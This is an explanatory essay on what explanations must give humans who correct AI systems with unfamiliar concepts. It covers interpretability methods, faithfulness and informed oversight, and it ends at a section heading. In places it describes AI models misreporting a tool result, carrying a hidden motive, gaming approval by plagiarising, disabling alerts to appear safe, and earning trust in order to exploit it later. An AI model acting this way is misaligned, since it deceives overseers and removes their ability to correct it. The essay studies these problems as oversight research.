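# What an explanation must give a human who has to correct an AI with unfamiliar concepts

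## Why correcting an AI depends on explanations

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, or a team with tools, judges what the system does and can correct it. The overseer can correct the system by stopping it, vetoing a plan, choosing another plan, or changing the goals or concepts it works with. To do this well, the overseer needs some explanation of what the system is doing and what will happen as a result.

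With an ordinary program, an engineer can often get that account by reading the code. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing line by line, and training produces a very large set of numbers with no notes explaining them. People rely on these systems anyway. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions that have begun to hand over judgment to a system without being able to fully examine how it reasons, and warns that such a system may be right so often that nobody can do without it.

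An explanation has to fill that gap, whether the AI writes it or researchers extract it from the network. This is harder when the AI reasons with concepts its overseers don't have.

### Concepts without names

In 2022, roboticists at Columbia Engineering gave a program raw video of a double pendulum, one arm swinging from the end of another, and had it search for the smallest set of variables that would describe the motion. Physicists use four: the angle and the angular velocity of each arm. The program, which had been given no physics, arrived at 4.7, which the team considered close enough. Two of its variables loosely tracked the angles of the arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including velocities, energies and various combinations, although the program predicted the pendulum's motion well. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables,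 but different ones.

The four textbook numbers fix the state of the pendulum, so the two unidentified variables that the program computed from the video must be functions of them. Nobody has a name or a short formula for these functions.

For oversight, an alien concept is a distinction that an AI uses to predict or decide and for which its overseers have no word or idea. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term for machine concepts that humans lack and that no explanation could effectively translate. It conjectures that few or no such concepts are vital to how neural networks behave, but gives no argument for this. The wider definition suits an overseer better, because a concept that takes her a year to learn is no use if she has to decide within days.

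People can learn some of an AI's unfamiliar concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by self-play, for concepts that carried information absent from human games. Four top grandmasters studied example positions and afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. They are among the best players alive, so the result is little evidence of how an average overseer would do.

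A familiar word can also hide a mismatch between an AI's concept and a human one. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, which the label encourages people to overlook. With a strange variable, by contrast, an overseer at least knows that she doesn't understand it.

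We can only guess how common alien concepts will be. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of everyday objects will stay close to human ones and that theoretical concepts will drift away, because physicists have kept replacing their basic concepts since the Greeks, while the concept "dog" has lasted. Mathematics may be providing a test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Most mathematicians then wanted to know how the AI did it and whether it developed new concepts in the process, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand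 why* reported.

### Ontology identification

A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI's model correspond to things humans have concepts for.

The standard illustration comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, in which programmers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know where the machine's model represents it. Suppose they build the model out of indivisible atoms and write a goal that counts atoms of type 6 bonded to four others of type 6. Evidence then points to nuclei and quantum fields instead. A person would redefine carbon as "a nucleus with six protons", but the machine's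 goal still refers to indivisible atoms, which don't exist in the real universe. According to the article, there was no known formula that would make the machine update its goal the way a person would.

An AI's concepts are sometimes easy to translate into human ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a human who thinks of an object as "in the building" or "out of the country", and an AI whose model has an entry for every point in space. A short program can go through the points, find the object and report the human category. They worry far more about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's model contains little that a human would recognise as an abstraction. They think language models may already do some of their thinking this way.

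### From defining values to spotting mistakes

Ontology identification began as a problem about goals. Anyone who wants an AI to pursue human values directly has to state those values in terms that refer to the right things in the AI's model, even as the model changes.

One hope is that people can fix an AI's errors as they arise if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even when it does not yet share them perfectly itself. Early errors may then shrink. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the process behind this idea: engineers test to find problems, understand them, and design fixes.

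Engineers have to find and understand an AI's errors themselves, and they can correct only what they can recognise as wrong. If a thief swaps the diamond in a vault for a fake that looks real on camera, the owner has no reason to overrule the AI guarding the vault, however willing the AI is to obey.

One possible fix is for the AI to ask people when it is unsure. Arbital objects that the AI would first need to find "programmers" in its new model. A more practical difficulty is that the AI has to put its question in words, and people can't answer a question that depends on a concept alien to them. The AI's explanation therefore has to solve the translation problem again. This is easier than translating all of human values, because the explanation only has to cover what bears on the decision at hand. But it is also harder, because somebody has to do it again for each decision, before the deadline.

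Overseers can sometimes do without an explanation if they have a quick and reliable test. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* observes that chess players trust engines whose moves they can't make sense of, because the engines are unquestionably better than they are. Lean, the software that checked the Riemann proof, rejects any step that does not follow, whether or not a human grasps the idea behind it, though a person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians meant. Many decisions have no reliable test, or have one whose result comes years too late.

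### The reservoir

In a fictional example, an AI sets the gates of a dam above a town every day. The engineers have told it to store as much water as it can for the summer and to prevent floods. From the records of many dams, the AI has learned to rely on an internal quantity, X, which varies with some mixture of rainfall, water level, how fast the level has changed and how long the ground has been wet. When X peaks, a flood follows within days. When X stays at a middling value for weeks, water seeping under the dam carries away a little soil, and after enough such seasons the foundation weakens. The engineers have gauges for rain, water level and inflow, but they have no gauge or name for X.

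This spring the AI plans to hold X at a middling value from March to June. That fills the reservoir and prevents any flood. The AI's model also predicts the erosion, but nobody gave the AI a goal about the foundation, so the prediction has no effect on the plan.

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from weather data and fixed facts about each catchment. They never gave it soil moisture or snow depth. They then fitted a simple regression, called a probe, to predict separate estimates of soil moisture and snow from the network's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. The fit was good (R² above 0.8), so the network had formed something like both quantities without being trained to.

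But fitting a probe requires data on the concept it is meant to find. Lees and colleagues note that the method cannot extract unknown information. They could look for soil moisture because hydrologists already had a concept of it and a matching dataset. The reservoir engineers have no such data for X.

### What each correction requires

The engineers could intervene in five ways, which call for very different amounts of knowledge.

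| Correction | What the engineers must know |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the AI | That letting it carry on is worse than working the gates by hand |
| Veto the spring plan | That this particular plan harms the dam, by whatever route |
| Choose another plan | How much water, flood risk and erosion each available plan would bring |
| Change the goal | Which outcomes the AI weighs and which it ignores, including in weather it hasn't met yet |
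| Change the concept | What X responds to, where the AI uses it, and what else would shift if they split it into a flood part and an erosion part |

One honest answer to a plain question is enough for a human to veto an AI's plan. Christiano and colleagues point out that evaluators who learn that a camera no longer shows the real room can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works. Choosing another plan requires the same kind of answer about every option, as well as a sense of how much each outcome matters.

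The step from plans to goals is bigger, because a goal governs decisions that nobody has seen yet. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, separate explanations that justify a particular decision from explanations that teach how the system decides in general. They also ask for explanations of how training produced the behaviour. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know where else it will make the same error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes more generally that the best explanation depends on its use. Someone who wants to make a crude intervention can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee how the system will perform.

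The order in the table is rough. For example, stopping a dam's controller during a storm is itself a plan, and the engineers need to know what the gates will do unattended.

### Successful correction and its three requirements

Correction succeeds when the overseer decides as they would if they knew and understood what the AI knows. Write D for the decision an overseer reaches from a body of information, H for what they know already, E for what they take away from the explanation, and M for everything the AI knows, fully understood. The condition is then

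D(H + E) = D(H + M).

E can be far smaller than M, since most of what the AI knows about the reservoir wouldn't change anyone's decision about the gates. The condition also has to hold across many decisions, because an engineer who vetoes everything will sometimes match the informed choice by luck. Meeting it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the AI may be wrong about the erosion. As a practical test of "understood", *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person understands a machine concept to the extent that they can predict its value on new examples. An engineer who can estimate X from a week of weather and gauge readings understands it well enough to use it.

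An explanation can fail to meet this standard if it misrepresents the AI's reasoning, leaves something out, or contains more than the overseer can take in.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Suppose the engineers read that the plan keeps the water high because the forecast for June is dry, and that it will fill the reservoir, prevent floods and wear away some soil under the dam. The explanation is in plain language and gets the consequences right, but the forecast played no part in the plan. The engineers could still veto the plan. If they try to repair the AI instead, they will adjust how it handles forecasts, and next spring it will hold X at the same middling value. They had no easy way to notice that the explanation was unfaithful. Sheh and Monteath stress that countless explanations fit any one decision but only one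 matches the process behind it, and that the user may be unable to tell which kind they have. The engineers could judge the explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing or reasonable it looks, whether or not it is faithful.

Coverage is how fully an explanation includes the facts the AI has that would change the overseer's decision. Alignment researchers use the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving an overseer all the information the AI has about how good its proposed action is. Suppose the explanation teaches the engineers to predict X from their own gauges and correctly reports that the AI limits X because peaks in X come before floods, but omits what weeks of moderate X do to the foundation. The engineers understand the explanation, and everything in it is true, but they approve a plan they would have rejected if they had known about the effect on the foundation.

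Fit is the degree to which an explanation uses concepts the overseer has or can learn, and is short enough for the overseer to check. A printout of every number in the network as it computed the plan would be faithful, and would contain the erosion forecast somewhere. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that such a dump comes straight from the decision process, but say that for all but the most trivial problems, nobody could understand it. A nine-hundred-page report in plain English that reaches the erosion on page 640 would help the engineers no more than the printout if the gates have to move by Friday.

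## The view that an explanation must be true to the computation

If engineers wrongly blame the June forecast for the reservoir plan, their fix won't change the plan. It will also interfere with a part that worked if the AI uses forecasts in autumn to decide how much room to leave for storms.

The main argument for putting faithfulness first is that a correction to an AI's goals or concepts has to act on whatever produced the behaviour. If the explanation gives some other reason, even a sensible one, the correction will either change nothing or change something the overseer did not want to change.

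Anthropic could have made this mistake with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Before release, testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. A first look at its internals turned up features related to deception, so the team suspected a lie. They then computed an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates which internal features caused which. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, it had already worked out 491 while processing the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's when the model wrote its answer. Training the model to be more honest would have targeted a motive that didn't produce the answer. (The signs of deception weren't spurious. They appeared after the model had written 491, which suggests that it then registered its report as false.)

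### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers used the terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" before 2020 but often conflated them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for evaluating them separately. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge will act on it.

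They also describe a fictional system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model decided. So users' success can't establish that an explanation is faithful. The example also limits the case for faithfulness, because the false explanations help these users accept and reject answers and would harm only someone who tried to repair the model.

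People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses information. They ask for a graded measure that would let researchers call an explanation faithful enough for a given use.

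### Three tests

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the factor it names and see whether the output changes. In the simplest version of this intervention, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, a researcher deletes the words that supposedly mattered most and checks whether the model's decision changes.

Researchers can do the same inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and from there at Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have made no difference. The features came from a substitute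 network built to imitate the original, but the original produced the answer, so the test is reasonably independent of the explanation. The test is slow, however, because each prompt takes a lot of human work.

A factor can look like the reason for an output and still do badly on this test. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some internal features responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others, so they seemed likely to be how the model keeps track of names. Removing one of them cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.7 points, against an average lead of 3.7, but removing fifteen at once left the model correct on 98% of the prompts. The most selective features also tended to have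 less effect on the output. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so this is little evidence of how common the problem is in recent models, but it shows that a network can mostly do without a feature that is very easy to label.

In counterfactual prediction, a reader of the explanation has to predict what the system will do on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts an output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader sees one case explained and predicts what happens when the input changes. A good reader may predict well without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict first without it and then with it, and counts the improvement as the explanation's contribution.

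*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The code multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the true range is 2 to 11. One explanation for the mistake is that the parameter names misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

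An explanation that passes this test describes the system's behaviour correctly but may still be wrong about the mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own accounts of their behaviour also help observers predict it. An explanation that is right only about behaviour is good enough for a programmer who can rename the parameters, but someone who wants to retrain the model so that names in general stop misleading it would want to know more about the mechanism.

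In the third test, **reconstruction**, researchers check whether somebody could recover the AI's internal state from the explanation alone. Suppose the dam's AI describes today's value of X as "like the third week of March 2019, but after a drier winter". If a second program can work out a value close to the real one from this sentence alone, the sentence contains most of the information in X. Researchers can run this test on any internal state, even one for which they have no concept. However, the sentence does not tell the engineers what the AI uses X for, and the test would not detect that omission.

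### Activation oracles

Two recent methods turn activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle begins as a copy of the model under study. Researchers run that model on some text, save its activations, and then write a prompt for the oracle containing a question and a row of placeholders. At each placeholder they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, rescaled so that the two have the same size:

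h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes an answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or supply the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from.

The harder test was recovering secrets, including a word that other researchers had trained models to hint at without ever using. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing technique that looks inside the network. It was only slightly better than competing techniques at recovering hidden instructions (59% against 52%). It is also often wrong, and it doesn't indicate which answers are uncertain.

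The bigger worry about faithfulness is text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to work out roughly what the original text was and then answers from the text as any reader would. Such an answer is a plausible guess about the passage and gives no information about what the model was computing. The secret-word test guards against this because the word doesn't appear in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train the habit away. They had one model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that the words of the first half wouldn't answer but its activations might. Together with smaller changes, such as feeding the oracle activations from several layers, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But they found that in many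 settings a person could still reach the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training requires questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by making reconstruction the goal of training. They make two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer (AV), takes an activation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor (AR), takes the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

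L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a description written by AV from h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a description that leads to a closer copy. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A program that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1.

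Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense, so the team begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, guessing what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one, and the two copies learn to translate between these summaries and the matching activations. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which training on reconstruction then raises to 0.6 to 0.8. In some early runs without the warm start, the score rose while the descriptions turned into garbled text. The formula doesn't reward readable English, so the readability comes from the warm start and from a penalty on drifting away from it.

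Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions by intervening on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet, and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the team replaced the activation instead of adding the difference to it, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme at all.

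In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model picked an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit mentioned no particular number, so this result is harder to explain than the earlier one, where adding "mouse" to an activation could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affects the choice, but point out that the experiment would look the same if that state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

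They also object more generally to using reconstruction as a standard. A description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly describing what the activation does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each description, the two would score equally.

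The evidence mostly supports this objection. An autoencoder that starts from absurd summaries can reach nearly the same reconstruction score even when 99.3% of its statements are implausible, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked an autoencoder for the open model Qwen3-8B through training. Reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got better and then worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem. In experiments on altered prompts, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a close copy of an activation does not always make the model behave as the original would.

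Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested both methods on counterfactual prediction. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Agents that could also consult an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder did no better than agents with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

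Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that none of their improvements to the autoencoder helped show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, better descriptions of activations won't show what caused an answer, and overseers who need to know will have to run experiments.

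The descriptions can still be useful even if they are often wrong, because an auditor can check the leads they provide by other means. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an AI auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

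### From an explanation to a fault in the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote that they were in despair, unable to sleep and drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, although most people who saw the exchange would blame the word "vodka". They had first gone through the original message token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), using a tool that Anthropic's system card calls an activation oracle and that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described as a natural language autoencoder. The tool's description already mentioned Russian at "next", well before "vodka", and at "sitting" it described broken English, probably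 translated from Russian. A separate method, which splits activations into simpler features, found that a feature for Russia also became active at "next".

They looked at five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would switch to, long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed fixated on the idea that this was the user's "real" native language, despite having almost no evidence.

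That suggested somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English for training and left the responses in the original language. Training on these pairs would reward a model for searching English messages for faint signs of a foreign author and replying in that author's language. The team searched the training data and found such pairs.

The repair is then to remove those pairs or translate their responses. A developer who believed the vodka theory might instead have trained the model not to guess people's nationality from what they drink, and the Arabic and Spanish cases would have continued. Finding the faulty pairs is good evidence for the diagnosis, but retraining the model without them and seeing the switching stop would be better evidence.

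The descriptions showed the researchers what the model was representing and when, but never mentioned training data. The researchers worked out its role themselves. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's graded notion of faithfulness better than a strict one. The repair depended on the descriptions being right about the model's early and persistent guess at the user's language, but they could be wrong about many other things.

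### Concept bottleneck models

Engineers can also build a system whose reasons are visible by design. A concept bottleneck model first turns the raw input into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen and named, then computes the output from those scores alone.

Suppose the reservoir engineers install a two-stage model. The first stage scores "wet soil", "snow on the hills" and "rising inflow" between 0 and 1, and the second uses those scores to set the gates. A sensor fails, and the model gives "wet soil" a score of 0.1. An engineer who has just walked along the muddy bank changes the score to 1, and the second stage recalculates the gate settings. By correcting a named concept, she has changed the output without retraining the model or investigating its internals.

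The gates in this design can depend only on the scores, so it looks ideal for anyone who puts faithfulness first. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against trusting such designs without testing them. Researchers treated attention, the part of a language model that weights the words in its input, as interpretable by design until experiments cast doubt on that view.

The usual objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which happens when a score between 0 and 1 carries more information than "wet" or "dry". If training rewards good flood control, the first stage may learn to give wet soil a score of 0.90 on ordinary days and 0.99 when X is near its peak, and the second stage may learn to open the gates at 0.99. An engineer looking at the screen sees wet soil both times. When she changes the faulty 0.1 to 1, she means only that the soil is wet, but the second stage treats the number as a flood warning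 and empties part of the reservoir.

The model would pass a simple intervention test, since changing the "wet soil" score does change the gates. That test confirms that the score has an effect, but not that its label is accurate. Šekrst and Geld found much the same gap in the experiment on rewards.

A natural language autoencoder is also a bottleneck, made of English sentences, and it could leak in the same way if phrasing or word order carried hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The engineers could run a similar check by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and seeing how much worse the gates perform.

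If the engineers then kept the scores rounded, they would stop most of the leak but lose the information about X, and would probably control floods less well. They could add a few unnamed scores for whatever the list leaves out, but nobody would know how to correct those. Or they could let training choose the concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention one such system, by Huang and colleagues, which answers questions about activations through a small set of learned concepts. Somebody then has to work out what each learned concept stands for. The engineers can't put X on their own list, so a bottleneck made of their concepts will either lose X or pass it along through another concept's score.

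## The view that an explanation must convey everything the AI knows that bears on the decision

The AI at the reservoir did not use its erosion forecast when it chose its spring plan, so an explanation could describe perfectly how it made that choice without mentioning erosion.

People who prioritize coverage conclude that an explanation must convey everything the AI knows that bears on the decision, including knowledge the AI didn't use to make it. Much of this thinking comes from Paul Christiano, who reached the view by asking how people could train an AI whose work they can't fully judge.

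### Informed oversight

In reinforcement learning, an AI acts, an overseer scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the AI knows something about an action that the overseer doesn't, training can favor actions that look better to her than they are. The problem of closing this gap in knowledge is called informed oversight.

Christiano's first example was an overseer who wants an AI to make original art but can't tell original work from plagiarism. If the AI copies an obscure painting, she gives the copy a high score, and the AI learns through training to copy obscure paintings.

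Being smarter than the AI may not help the human. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weak agent A that produces an action y and receives a score B(y) from a stronger agent B, who wants A to maximize the true value U(y). If A couldn't tell where B's scores would be too high or too low, it could do no better than aim at U(y). But if A makes pictures by copying others, it knows which ones are copies, while B would have to compare each picture with every other picture in existence to find out.

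In a later example, an AI defends a computer system, and the owner rewards it whenever she concludes that nobody has attacked her. The AI searches for actions that lead her to this conclusion, and one of them is to disable whatever would have alerted her. She could watch every bit that crosses the network, as the AI does, and still miss this, because a harmless-looking string of bits can do enormous damage. To recognize the danger, she would have to understand what the AI understands about those bits.

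LessWrong's entry *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. That helps only if she knows something about how the agent's mind works, which is difficult when the agent is a neural network.

The AI's advantage comes from gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that its outputs score slightly better. The trained network may have picked up regularities in the data that no person has noticed. The overseer can study the same data, but nothing guarantees that she will find them.

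She could also ask the AI to justify each action, but Christiano gave two reasons why this might fail. First, she sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an AI trained to win her approval gains nothing by telling her. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* tries to solve this problem by rewarding informative explanations. Second, the AI may know something because of a complicated pattern in its training data, which a hint wouldn't convey. She could protect herself by refusing every plan she can't understand, but she would lose all the plans that work for reasons nobody has figured out yet.

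### Facts without the mechanism

Christiano thinks the overseer needs the facts that the model knows, which is a good deal less than understanding everything the AI does. His example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It finds a good line far faster than a person could by hand, yet he thinks it probably knows nothing that its user doesn't.

At the reservoir, knowing the facts would be enough for a veto, though not for a repair.

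An overseer may rely on a method she can't explain, provided its record covers what she uses it for. Christiano imagines a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose intuitions about theorems keep turning out to be right when somebody finds a proof. It is reasonable to trust the next one. But if the same intuitions also suggest things that nobody can check, we can't tell from the record whether the method produces truths there too or only where somebody can check.

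The simpler hypothesis is much more likely for a human mathematician, but it is dangerous to assume it of an AI that might tell the truth now to earn trust and exploit that trust later. No record of past answers would reveal such a plan, so the overseer would have to discover it by examining the system's internals.

### Ascription universality

To check whether an overseer knows everything an AI knows, we first have to say what it means for an AI to know something. Christiano attempted this in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He compares a question-answering system A, such as a team of people with AI tools, with a computation C, such as a neural network.

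A's beliefs are what A answers when asked. C may not be able to answer questions, so an observer has to infer its beliefs, and Christiano allows any reasonable way to do this. If C plays chess, the observer can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position for its move to make sense. If C returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 if that number were not prime, then C in some sense knows that 113327 is prime. By the same reasoning, if a number inside the reservoir AI rises whenever soil is about to wash out from under the dam, the AI knows about the erosion.

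Christiano then has to define what it means for A to be better informed than C. He asks whose estimate a third party would rely on. He can't require A to be more accurate about everything, because a person who learns a true fact will still revise some of their other estimates in the wrong direction.

Write 𝔼 for the third party's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. Let Φ be any simple piece of information about A's and C's expectations, such as what each of them implies about some quantity. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity Y and every such Φ,

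𝔼[Y | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[Y] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In words, the third party's best guess at Y equals her best guess at A's estimate of Y, whatever she learns about the two sets of estimates.

Suppose Y is the amount of soil that will wash out by June. The engineers, with all their tools, estimate 2 tonnes, while the AI's activations imply 40. If a dam inspector who hears both figures still expects 2 tonnes, she must think the engineers have already accounted for whatever relevant information the AI has. If she moves towards 40 at all, she thinks the AI has information they missed, so the engineers don't dominate it.

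No fixed team could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets A's resources grow with the complexity of C. Ideally, A never needs much more than C uses. A system that dominates every computation when its resources grow this way is "ascription universal".

An overseer like this would solve informed oversight. If the AI picks one plan over another because she scores it higher, she believes it is the better plan, and anyone who trusts her beliefs over the AI's has to agree. She would also be hard to trick. If an AI designed a computer with a hidden way in that attackers could actually use, she would know about it. Christiano concedes that an AI could still fool her by luck if it acted on an assumption that she reasonably considered silly but that turned out to be right.

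A bigger weakness is that the definition depends on who the third party is. An inspector who knows a chemical fact that the engineers don't can't defer to them about everything. Christiano accepts that Google's engineers might consider their AI well overseen while a user with different beliefs does not. He hopes someone will find a definition without this dependence, probably by working out what makes a belief justified, which philosophers have long tried to do.

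Dominance also covers far more than the engineers need, since it applies to every quantity, including those that would not change what they do with the gates. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand which facts matter.

### Reasoning without an argument

Christiano expects some of the hardest computations to dominate to be ones that work well for no reason anyone can give. His example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will go up today. Nobody designed it. A search through many simple programs turned it up because it predicted well on past data. It works by filling in a square table of numbers:

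1. Each row, with its matching column, stands for a statement that may be true or false. Row 0 stands for "the market will go up today". The other rows have no labels.
2. The entry in row i and column j plays the part of the probability that statements i and j are both true, so the entries have to obey certain rules. If statement i is known to be true, entry (i, j) must equal entry (j, j), the probability of j alone. If i and j together imply k, entry (i, j) can't be larger than entry (i, k). The table must also be positive semidefinite, which follows from the fact that the average of a squared quantity is never negative.
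3. Many tables obey these rules. The program picks the one with the largest log determinant, a single number computed from the whole table, and outputs entry (0, 0) as the probability that the market will go up.

If the forecasts are good, the rest of the table probably contains accurate beliefs too. Perhaps row 12 tracks whether a large bank is about to fail. The program's owner would want to know this, but nothing in the program refers to banks.

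Christiano can give a sort of argument for why such a table should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think an overseer can count on having such an argument. Finding the argument is a separate job from finding the program and might be much harder. A version that people could follow might be far longer than the program. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument behind it.

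The overseer would have to learn from the program's success instead. She would look for a way to interpret the rows that makes the program's rules match things she already knows about the world. For example, row 12 might mean that the bank will fail. If a single interpretation explains both why the program follows those rules and why its forecasts come true, she has some reason to believe the rest of the table under that interpretation.

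Christiano hopes that finding the reading isn't much harder than finding the program, though he admits that all this is speculative. If he is right, an overseer can learn what an AI knows from a translation of its conclusions and grounds for trusting them, without any justification of how it reasons.

### The diamond vault

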